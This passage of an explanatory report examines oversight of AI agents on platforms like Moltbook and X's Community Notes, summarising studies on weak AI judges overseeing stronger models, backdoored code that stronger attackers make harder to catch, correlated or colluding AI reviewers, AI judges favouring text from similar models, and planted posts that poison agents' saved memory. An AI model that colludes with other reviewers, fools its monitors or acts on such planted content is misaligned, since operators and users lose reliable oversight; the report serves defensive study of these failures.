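Debate's 51.7 percent win rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The win rates in the other games are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

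These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps has a 90 percent chance, all three succeed only 73 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, but even then the chance of success generally fell as the gap in strength between the first and last models widened.

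In Backdoor Code, the game closest to the disputed guide, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to a forum. They come from lines fitted to the results of simple games, in which models current in early 2025 acted as adversaries because they were instructed to. The general pattern is more believable, and an operator can respond to it by saving its strongest model for appeals and suspicious posts.

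### When a hundred judges count as two

An operator could also try to make up for a weak reviewer by using several. Suppose three reviewers each approve 10 percent of scams. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one scam in 1,000. If they are copies of one model and make identical mistakes, all three will approve one scam in ten, the same as a single reviewer would.

Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average verdict of n equally correlated judges is as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent ones:

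effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average fluctuates by chance. With n independent judges, this variance is one judge's variance divided by n. A correlation of ρ between judges' errors multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each judge's errors partly repeat those of the other n − 1.

| Judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
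|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 counts as at most two independent judges. The formula covers only chance variation. If every judge wrongly believes that installation guides are always safe, adding more judges will not correct the error.

An operator can estimate ρ, the correlation between moderators' errors, from expert-labeled posts. Suppose two moderators are each right about 90 percent of posts. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, a total of 82 percent. If they are actually right or wrong together on 95 percent, that is 13 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives an error consistency of 0.72. For judges with equal accuracy, error consistency equals the correlation between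 their errors. A hundred moderators with a correlation of 0.72 would be worth about 1.4 independent ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to include each model's confidence and which wrong answer it gives. They had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

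For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 51 percent. A moderator could be similarly lenient toward agents that run on a related model, although the study didn't test moderation.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike, even when the models come from different developers. A moderator and a reviewer from different companies may therefore be less independent than they seem. The models are now old and the tests were multiple-choice, so an operator would need to measure how often its moderator and reviewer make the same mistakes on its own platform's posts.

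Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges also suggest that the variety of judges matters more than their number. Going from three judges to seven produced no significant gain. When seven different judges discussed a case after the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. Judges on the varied panels differed in assigned personality as well as model, so either could explain the improvement.

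Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Human groups did best when members voted separately after reading the debate, which raised their accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Discussion among the people brought no further improvement. For the disputed guide, an operator should therefore collect each reviewer's verdict before any of them sees the others'. Reviewers might also collude, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that their verdict was right, however different their models were.

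### Do AI judges favor machine-written text?

AI judges may also prefer the way other models write. In *AI–AI bias*, a *PNAS* study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models had to recommend one from each pair, and the researchers also asked people for their preferences.

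| Share choosing the text written by GPT-4 | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

AI judges preferred machine-written product descriptions much more often than people did, which suggests that the judges were responding to something other than quality. But only 13 people took part, and the gap depended on which model wrote the text. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, AI judges and people chose them about equally often (56 and 57 percent). Some AI judges also tended to pick whichever text came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders to reduce this effect.

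Hiring may have the same problem. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applicants may favor résumés written by the same model, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026).

On Moltbook, where agents write most posts, a general preference for machine text would benefit nearly everyone equally. It could matter more in appeals, where an owner who personally explains why the weather guide is harmless might do worse than one whose agent writes the same explanation. An operator can test for this by having a model rewrite human appeals without changing the facts, then comparing the verdicts on the two versions.

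### Weighting and diversifying reviewers

Johnson's design hides reviewers' votes until voting closes, which is meant to keep reviewers independent. It also gives more weight to reviewers with a good record. Each reviewer starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and its basic reputation is the fraction of its results that are successes. After eight real successes and two real failures, that would be 9/12, or 0.75. The final weight also depends on how much other trusted agents trust the reviewer.

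Johnson tested part of the design by simulating 100 agents, which were simple programs with fixed behaviors, not language models. In one scenario, 40 percent were honest and the rest were lazy, malicious, broken or otherwise unreliable. Of the items the system accepted, 82.6 percent were good, compared with 79.1 percent under a simple majority vote. With 25 percent honest agents, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 percent.

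Hiding votes made the most difference. Without it, the share of good items fell by more than eight points in both scenarios. Reputation weights added 3.2 points in the milder scenario and 6.9 in the harsher one, while discussion before voting had no significant effect. The benefit of hidden votes depends partly on the simulation's design, because Johnson programmed a tenth of the agents to copy the voter with the highest reputation. Real models might copy each other more or less than that.

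Johnson also replayed human ratings of 1,670 real Community Notes. When a note had 15 ratings or fewer, the weighted system matched X's final decision slightly more often than a simple majority did (99.5 percent against 98.0 percent). With more than 200 ratings, it matched less often (95.0 percent against 98.2 percent). Weighting may therefore be most useful when only a few reviewers look at each post.

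Reputation can also reinforce correlated errors, because a reviewer gains it by voting with the winning side. If most reviewers run on the same model, they will usually win and gain reputation, even when they share a mistake. A reviewer on a different model that catches the mistake will lose reputation unless a later dispute reverses the decision. Johnson acknowledges the problem and hopes that open participation will attract varied reviewers, but the design doesn't require variety.

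*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the total influence of agents running on the same model. The system also checks the quality of each new answer, so an agent can't build up a good record and then use it to push through a bad decision.

The tests of MiniRep used groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and labeling emotions in text. In mathematics, MiniRep got 62.0 percent of answers right under attack, compared with 54.4 percent for the best alternative. In programming, the two were almost equal (78.2 and 77.9 percent). In emotion labeling, the task closest to moderation, MiniRep had more exact matches (21.2 against 19.6 percent) but scored lower on a measure that gives partial credit. These tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from limiting similar agents.

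| Design | Tested | Proposed but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Curation | Hidden votes and reputation weights, in a simulation without language models | Accepting items when nobody objects; arbitration; structured discussion between real models; penalties, which the simulation never triggered |
| MiniRep | The complete system, on stored answers from language models | Use with answers that agents revise during a debate |

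To use MiniRep, an operator has to know which model each agent runs on. It knows this about its own moderators, so it could use MiniRep for a panel reviewing the disputed guide. But the owners of agents on Moltbook choose their models privately. If the operator asked, an owner with fifty copies of one agent could claim to use several different models.

### Looking inside the model

All these methods use only a reviewer's output. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it works, which might reveal that a moderator recognized an attack and approved it anyway. Only whoever runs the model can see that activity, so Meta could examine a moderator it runs itself, but not the Claude and GPT models behind many of Moltbook's agents. Goel and colleagues compared models by their answers partly because this also works for models available only through an API.

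## Can people keep the deciding vote when AI writes at scale?

Community Notes, which adds short corrections called notes to misleading posts on X, is the largest test of having AI systems write and people judge. AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but volunteers still rate them, and X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. People have kept the deciding vote so far, but software now chooses much of what they vote on, and many notes never get enough ratings for a decision.

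### From a request to a published note

Suppose a post presents an old photo of a flood as this week's, and several readers ask for a note. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X handles such requests. X adds the post to a feed that AI writers can read. The most active of these is the Community Writer, which X's own team runs and which proposed 41 percent of all notes in June 2026. One of its models predicts whether any note on the post is likely to succeed, and the writer skips the post if success is unlikely.

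Two versions of the language model Grok then search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes. Other models look for reasons to reject the drafts. One compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, which in this case would have to contain exactly the same flood photo. Another compares the draft with the writer's last 100 successes and 100 failures.

If a draft survives, volunteers see it labeled as AI-generated and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Once it has three ratings, another model checks it every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed. The writer can propose a revision after one hour, and again after three, if the note is still undecided. A note that meets the conditions for publication appears under the post for everyone.

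In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let raters explain what is wrong with a draft. An experienced note writer flags a post, and a language model drafts the note. A rater might then object, for example, that the source shows a different river. The system decides whether to accept the suggestion, and raters then rate any new version afresh. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May.

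Final versions scored higher than first drafts, so the criticism seems to have helped. But software selected which criticism to use. It fully or partly adopted 37.7 percent of suggestions about sources and 1.2 percent of those that expressed a personal or moral judgment.

### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from raters who usually disagree. X's main version predicts how each person will rate each note, on a scale where "not helpful" is 0, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "helpful" is 1:

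predicted rating = general constant + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

The rater term is high for people who find most notes helpful. The rater's and the note's positions lie on an axis of disagreement that the software learns from past ratings, without anyone specifying what the disagreement is about. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X this axis closely matches politics, with left-leaning raters at negative values and right-leaning raters at positive ones. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for the rater's generosity and shared views.

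As of November 2026, a note is marked helpful if its note term is at least 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some smaller conditions, which Laprevotte (2026) lists in *Needs More Ratings*. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note is marked not helpful if its note term is −0.08 or lower. Notes with terms between the two thresholds need more ratings.

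For example, suppose 90 raters have position +1 and 10 have position −1, the general constant is 0.2, and all the rater terms are zero.

| | Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Overall approval | Note term | Note's position | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one camp | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Liked by both camps | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

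For the first note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. For the second, it predicts 0.8 for both camps. The first note would win a simple vote, but only the second passes the threshold.

The table leaves out a penalty that pulls the note term toward zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero:

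note term = average unexplained approval × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and unexplained approval is what remains of a rating after subtracting the other terms. With ten ratings, the second note's term would be only 0.32, and it would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty prevents a handful of friends from publishing a note, but a good note can also fail because too few people saw it. A mildly favorable rating can even lower a note's score, because it increases k while adding little approval.

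X can also publish notes that don't meet the 0.40 threshold. In late 2025, it added a second scoring model that lets it publish notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main formula, only 59.2 percent of the notes that X published met both the 0.40 threshold and the limit on position.

### Do raters approve of AI notes?

Li and Bakker of MIT built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.07 percent reached helpful status, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes.

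That comparison favors the human writers. X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write notes on them immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, so the penalty for having few ratings affected the AI notes more.

Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer.

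| Share reaching helpful status | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Rescored using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Requiring 30 ratings also introduces a bias, because it excludes 58 percent of the AI notes but only 36 percent of the human ones. Matching notes by time is cleaner, but it leaves only 190 AI notes. When the same people rated every note on a post, AI notes had a slightly higher average note term (0.21 against 0.18), a statistically significant difference. So AI notes were probably about as likely to be published as human notes when both had an equal chance of being seen. AI notes were also much less likely to end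 up marked as not helpful (1.12 against 4.13 percent of all notes).

The study's claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum needs some qualification. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all approved of AI notes more on average than human ones. But in a model that accounts for differences between individual raters and notes, the advantage was about 0.10 points among neutral raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI writer also had trouble recognizing when a correction was unnecessary, and sometimes treated jokes as factual claims. On average, critical raters chose "note not needed" for 36.6 percent of AI notes and 25.7 percent of human ones.

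Human votes did stop some errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how raters blocked AI drafts that called President Trump a private citizen. But a draft can spread without approval. An AI writer wrongly claimed that a video of a Boston protest was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

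### How X saves raters' effort

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose 86.0 percent between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on their own product, but X publishes the data others would need to check the count.

The increase comes from comparing two dates, so it can't show what would have happened without AI. It may also hide a decline in the number of notes shown from other writers. The Community Writer wrote 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. If its share was the same in September, all other writers together had about 11 percent fewer notes shown than before AI writers arrived. AI may not have caused any such decline, because Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in October 2025 that the number of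 active note authors had mostly fallen that year.

More notes are useful only if people have time to rate them. X therefore makes AI writers pass an entry test, which checks 50 notes for broken links, abuse and opinionated language. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to publish a note for rating.

After that, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes

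A writer with 15 helpful notes and 5 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10 percent and may submit 50 notes a day. A writer with a hit rate of 20 percent may submit 500. An AI writer therefore gains little by sending raters many weak notes.

The Community Writer filters out most posts before anyone votes. In June, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The writer kept 116,649 of them, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Raters approved notes on 946 of those posts. Without the filters, raters would have had many times more drafts to judge.

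The Community Writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown while using 22 percent of all ratings, or about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as the other writers. Early deletion accounts for some of this difference, because a failing note stops collecting ratings once it is deleted. The writers also chose different posts, so the figures don't show how much effort the filters would save on the same material.

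These savings give software more influence over the outcome. People decide whether a proposed note appears, but the Community Writer's models select which posts to write about and can withdraw a note after three ratings. The models learned from earlier human ratings, so they predict what raters will approve, which isn't always what is true. People can still write a note on any post, which limits the software's control, but 42 percent of the posts with a published note in June had no note proposed by a person.

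### When too few people vote

Even with these filters, raters can't keep up. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status, and 54 percent of the undecided notes in June had fewer. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had failed only the 0.40 threshold. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had, but 44 percent of the older notes in that group received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

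Revising notes makes the shortage of raters worse. The system treats each revision as a new note, and only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, even when De and colleagues counted all its versions together. Only 1.8 percent of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. The choice of posts may explain some of this gap, because 76.5 percent of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note.

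De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how the others' ratings would have changed. This would save effort, but it would mean publishing some text partly based on votes for an earlier draft.

Laprevotte proposes a different way to make each rating count for more. X would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on each of eight measures of support and opposition from both camps, as those of five already published notes. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 to those X had published. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, and 85.8 percent of their ratings for the added notes were favorable, compared with 90.8 percent for the notes X had published.

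The proposal would also make some attacks harder and others easier. In Laprevotte's tests, adding the rule cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 to 5.6 percent. But the share that five accounts working together could get published rose from 4.0 to 17.7 percent. Requiring fewer ratings saves time partly by giving each remaining rater more influence, whether or not that rater is honest.

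### Well-supported notes that never appear

More ratings wouldn't help when the two camps disagree about the facts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer cited changing vote totals on the Associated Press website as evidence that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations, and fact-checkers quickly explained them. People and AI systems both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process.

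One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the formula makes it likely on the most divided subjects. The rule that blocks one-sided notes also lets a large enough camp block an accurate one, because the note term stays low if that camp rejects the note, however many supporters the note has.

DiResta also found it harder than she expected to make her bot accurate. Many election offices' websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to report what an official has already said. She still approves each note herself before submitting it, which adds a human decision that the voting system doesn't require.

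### X's own AI writers

Community Notes began as a way for users, rather than the company, to correct posts. AI has made it less clear who corrects them. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 percent of the notes visible that month, and described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. A month earlier, Miller and colleagues had written that the Community Writer used several accounts and that its published code listed them.

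X runs the main note writer, sets the rules for competing writers and maintains the formula that scores them all. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same entry test and quotas as all other writers. Human raters can reject its notes, so X can't publish whatever it likes through it.

Raters have less protection against what the AI leaves out. If the Community Writer ignored posts about a subject that was awkward for X, raters would have no proposed note to vote on unless someone else wrote one. Outsiders can look for such gaps because X publishes the scoring code and the data. De and colleagues, for example, ran the main scoring model on the entire history of notes. Few platforms give outsiders this much information, though X could stop publishing the data.

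### What an agent-only forum could use

Moltbook could adopt the entry test, quotas tied to results and public scoring data without much change. It would also need human raters, because people can't currently vote there. Agents would be a poor substitute, because their votes are a weak indicator of quality and similar models can make the same mistakes.

Human raters would need some identity check, or one person could create accounts in both camps. Community Notes contributors must have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The verified owners of Moltbook's agents would be a convenient pool of raters, but they have an interest in approving their own agents' posts.

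*Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's model uses only one axis of disagreement. On a forum full of token promotions, the strongest division might be between people who promote tokens and everyone else. A warning about a token scam would then need support from the promoters. An operator would have to check what the axis represented before using it to decide anything, and would still need a direct way to remove scams and malicious code.

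People couldn't vote on every post either. At ten ratings each and 30 seconds a rating, Moltbook's 31,629 daily posts in late February would have required about 2,640 hours of work a day. Voting on the most disputed 1 percent would have taken about 26 hours a day, which a small group of volunteers could manage. Voting would still be slow compared with Moltbook's agents, which often reply within a minute. In Li and Bakker's study, the human notes that reached helpful status took a median of 5.9 hours to do so. Votes would suit appeals, or a ruling on one post that the operator then applies to thousands of copies.

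Raters on X mostly judge whether a claim is true and whether the source supports it. Raters on an agent forum would also have to judge what a post might make an agent do. They would need to see the text exactly as agents receive it, including anything not visible on the web page, with a plain explanation of any commands. For a disputed installation guide, they would need the result of running it on an isolated test machine. They should also see how many other accounts have posted the same text.

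If an AI system wrote the explanation, raters would need to know which model it was, who ran it and what evidence it used. The website *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* is already a small example of this. The owner of a bot that writes notes on X uses it to publish every step the bot takes, so that others can see how it reached its conclusion.

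## Which corrections change what the agents do?

Audits, appeals and human votes can identify a bad post or a badly behaved agent, but somebody still has to change how the agents behave. Moltbook's operator has mostly tried to do this by editing the instruction files that agents fetch from its server. Zerhoudi and colleagues treated these edits as natural experiments, which are events that weren't planned as research but let researchers compare behavior before and after. Activity changed sharply after several of the edits, but it is much less clear that the edits caused all of those changes.

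### Six edits to the instruction files

For each edit, the researchers compared the seven days before it with the seven days after. The last edit has only four days after it because the data ended then.

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day per agent, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
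| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" submolt | Daily crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629; the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
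| About 1 March | A redesigned heartbeat checklist | Daily posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 |

The redesign replaced an eight-step checklist with four steps. It made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the first priority and made upvoting an explicit step. The new text also included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while".

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints, such as caps on actions and filters on content, work but that soft guidance does not. They say agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist.

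### How much did the edits cause?

Moltbook applied each edit to the whole site, so there was no control group of agents still following the old instructions. The edits also came close together, and only the crypto ban was in place for a full week before the next one. Moltbook added the comment limit on the day the database leak became public, just before the site went offline for about 44 hours, so we can conclude little from the lack of a visible effect.

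The crypto ban looks much less effective when crypto posts are compared with the other posts in the same submolt. Crypto posts fell by 83 percent, but their share of the submolt fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, so the other posts there fell by about 79 percent even though the ban didn't apply to them. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. On this estimate, the ban removed roughly 900 of the 20,000 crypto posts a day that disappeared. Most of the drop was probably the end of a sitewide surge, which had reached almost 149,000 posts a day in the week before the ban.

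The ban may have had a delayed effect, since crypto's share had fallen to 15.1 percent in the week before 25 February. The share then rose to 53.1 percent, higher than before the ban. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that promoters got around the new puzzle or benefited from the looser following rules.

The caps on new agents raise a similar problem. First-day posts hardly changed (3.8 before, 3.6 after), so nearly all of the 88 percent drop came from other actions, presumably comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments could only have caused that drop if a few extremely active new agents had written most of the earlier comments. That is possible, but the week before the caps also included the site's record of 2.2 million comments in a day. By 11 February, comments across the whole site had dropped below 10,000 a day, so accounts that the caps didn't cover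 were commenting less too.

It is also doubtful that Moltbook enforced all its "hard" limits. The four accounts in the comment farm that Li identified wrote about 33,000 comments each, mostly on 5 February, five days after Moltbook announced its limit of 100 a day. New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day under a cap of three, although some may have registered earlier and started posting later. By spring, the servers were enforcing at least some limits. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that agents that reached a rate limit kept waking up but produced nothing visible.

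The puzzle is a better example of a constraint that doesn't depend on an agent's cooperation. An agent receives a short arithmetic problem written as text with stray symbols, and has five minutes to answer. Its post stays pending and out of public view until it does, and ten failures suspend the account.

The puzzle may have hidden most of the surge in posts from readers, although Zerhoudi and colleagues consider it a failure because spam rose after it appeared. The share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent. If only those posts were public, the number readers could see rose 19 percent, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while the total rose 160 percent. However, some posts already carried a "verified" or "pending" label before 25 February, so Moltbook may have begun checking earlier than its files indicate. The researchers' crawler could also collect pending posts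 through the public API, so other programs might have been able to read them too.

The exact date of the checklist's redesign is unknown. The comparison splits the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first captured the new version, so some of the "before" days may have come after the change. Posting after the split was still 45 percent higher than before 25 February. The 48 percent fall could be partly an effect of the checklist and partly the end of another surge.

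### Explicit steps and general advice

Even if all these effects were real, they wouldn't fit a simple division between hard constraints and soft guidance. The crypto ban was a sentence in a text file, and Zerhoudi and colleagues don't show that the server blocked anything. They also count the instruction not to post without a reason among the constraints that worked, though it too was just text and left the decision to the agent.

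Agents may follow explicit steps and prohibitions but ignore general advice, though upvoting on Moltbook offers only mixed support for this. The platform's reference file had long recommended upvoting. After it became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. Replying to comments on one's own posts became the first priority, with no visible effect. Post authors took part in 13.1 percent of threads before the redesign and 12.7 percent after. Four days may have been too short to see a change.

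Zerhoudi and colleagues are inconsistent about why agents don't return to the threads they start. They attribute it to the language models in one passage and to the missing step in the checklist in another. The difference matters to an operator, who can rewrite a checklist in minutes but can't retrain the models that agents' owners have chosen.

Examples may influence agents as much as instructions do. Every example post in the archived files is addressed to "general", and 63.4 percent of all posts went there. Nearly two-thirds of the posts in "general" were automated token spam. Without that spam, "general" would still have almost 300,000 posts, while the median submolt has two.

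Operators probably benefit more from asking what happens when an agent ignores a rule. If the server rejects a new agent's 21st comment, the limit works whether or not the agent has read it. An instruction file only affects agents that fetch and follow it, and a script that posts token commands may do neither. Written instructions are still the only way to ask agents to use judgment, such as deciding whether they have anything worth posting.

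Moltbook's operator could test how well its instructions to agents work by giving a new checklist to a randomly chosen half of them for two weeks. Outside observers can't run that test, so they have to rely on edits that Moltbook makes for its own reasons, several at a time.

### Changing what agents see

An operator can also change the feed instead of the instructions. Li, Wertz and colleagues simulated this with 13,835 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real posts from X and chose which to like, repost or comment on, and whom to follow.

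In an unmodified feed, news accounted for 1.1 percent of the agents' actions. Replacing two random posts with news raised this to 7.6 percent, and also moving those two posts to the first and third places in the feed raised it to 40.8 percent. Doubling the number of news posts without moving them raised it to only 12.0 percent.

For agents that read a ranked feed, the position of posts can evidently matter far more than their quantity. The study tested moving posts up but not moving harmful ones down, though a post that leaves the top places would probably lose much of its influence. The study's one small model may also give unusual weight to the start of a list. On Moltbook, a change in ranking wouldn't affect an agent that sorts by "new".

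Ranking seems to have less effect on how a network develops. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform where 500 agents, based on American survey respondents, could post, repost and follow each other. Over 10,000 steps, the agents mostly followed others from their own political party, and about 10 percent of users gained 75 to 80 percent of all followers. Users with more extreme views were slightly more popular. The researchers then tested six changes to the feeds and profiles, running each one five times.

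| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers newest first | The most popular user averaged 56 followers instead of 203, but extreme users had a larger advantage |
| Favor posts with few reposts | The most popular user averaged 132 followers; political separation didn't change |
| Favor posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favor posts that a classifier scores highly for empathy and reasoning | Extreme users lost much of their advantage and following across parties rose slightly, but attention became more concentrated |
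| Hide follower and repost counts | Agents followed and reposted more; the network's structure barely changed |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

None of the six changes solved all three problems, and the two most effective ones each made another problem worse. Larooij and Törnberg made the changes stronger than a real platform probably would, so they regard the effects as upper limits.

Some of the gains may be due to chance. The researchers measured political separation on a scale where −1 means that agents follow only their own side and 0 means an even mix. Favoring empathy and reasoning improved the average from −0.84 to −0.74, but one of the five unmodified runs also scored −0.74. The agents were imitating American voters, and Moltbook's agents have different instructions, so it would be a mistake to expect the same numbers there. The trade-offs are a good reason for an operator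 to measure more than the problem it is trying to fix.

### Comparing the corrections

Almost all the ways of correcting a platform like Moltbook belong to its operator.

| Correction | Who can make it | How soon it works | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a post | Operator | Before other agents read it | Yes, by releasing the post |
| Lower a post's rank | Operator | When an agent next loads the feed | Yes |
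| Remove a post | Operator | At once, for new readers | They can restore the post, but can't erase copies or memories of it |
| Limit posting rates | Operator | At the next request, if the server enforces the limit | Yes |
| Edit the instruction file | Operator | At an agent's next visit, usually within 30 minutes | They can restore the file, but can't reverse what agents did in the meantime |
| Reset credentials | Operator | At once | No; each owner has to obtain a new key |
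| Suspend an owner | Operator | At once, on the site | Yes |
| Shut the site | Operator | At once, on the site | Yes, if the operator keeps the data |
| Change an agent's settings | Agent owner | At the agent's next session | Yes, apart from what the agent has already done |
| Switch an agent off | Agent owner | At once | Yes |

Outside observers can't use any of these. They can only persuade someone who can, as Wiz did when it reported the exposed database.

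Speed matters because agents read posts soon after they appear. The median first comment on a Moltbook post arrives after 55 seconds, so by the time a moderator removes a dangerous post ten minutes later, many agents have already read it. Holding posts that contain commands or links to software for ten minutes before publishing them would be safer, provided that a person or a program checks them during that time, and would inconvenience honest agents very little.

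Resetting credentials and shutting down the site are the bluntest corrections, because they disrupt honest agents along with the rest. They are justified when an intruder may hold every agent's key, as after the database leak. A reset also removes every account whose owner doesn't return.

Suspending an owner is more precise but may not deter anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and nearly all of them had exactly one agent, whereas Li's earlier data had suggested about three. The median account had no followers, and 71.1 percent had a default picture and no description. An owner who loses an account like that loses almost nothing and can open another.

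### Why deleting a post may not delete its effect

An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat runs in the same session as its conversation with its owner, so a post it reads in the background stays in its working memory, often without the owner seeing it. If the owner later asks the agent to save what it has learned, the agent may copy a false claim from that post into its permanent notes. It loads these notes in future sessions, usually with no record of where the claim came from.

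Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested this on a private copy of Moltbook. They planted posts that recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted risky financial products or cited academic papers that didn't exist. Five agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, read the posts during a heartbeat. The agents then did unrelated work, and the researchers asked them, more or less forcefully, to save their notes. In a fresh session, each agent then had to complete a task where the false claim was relevant.

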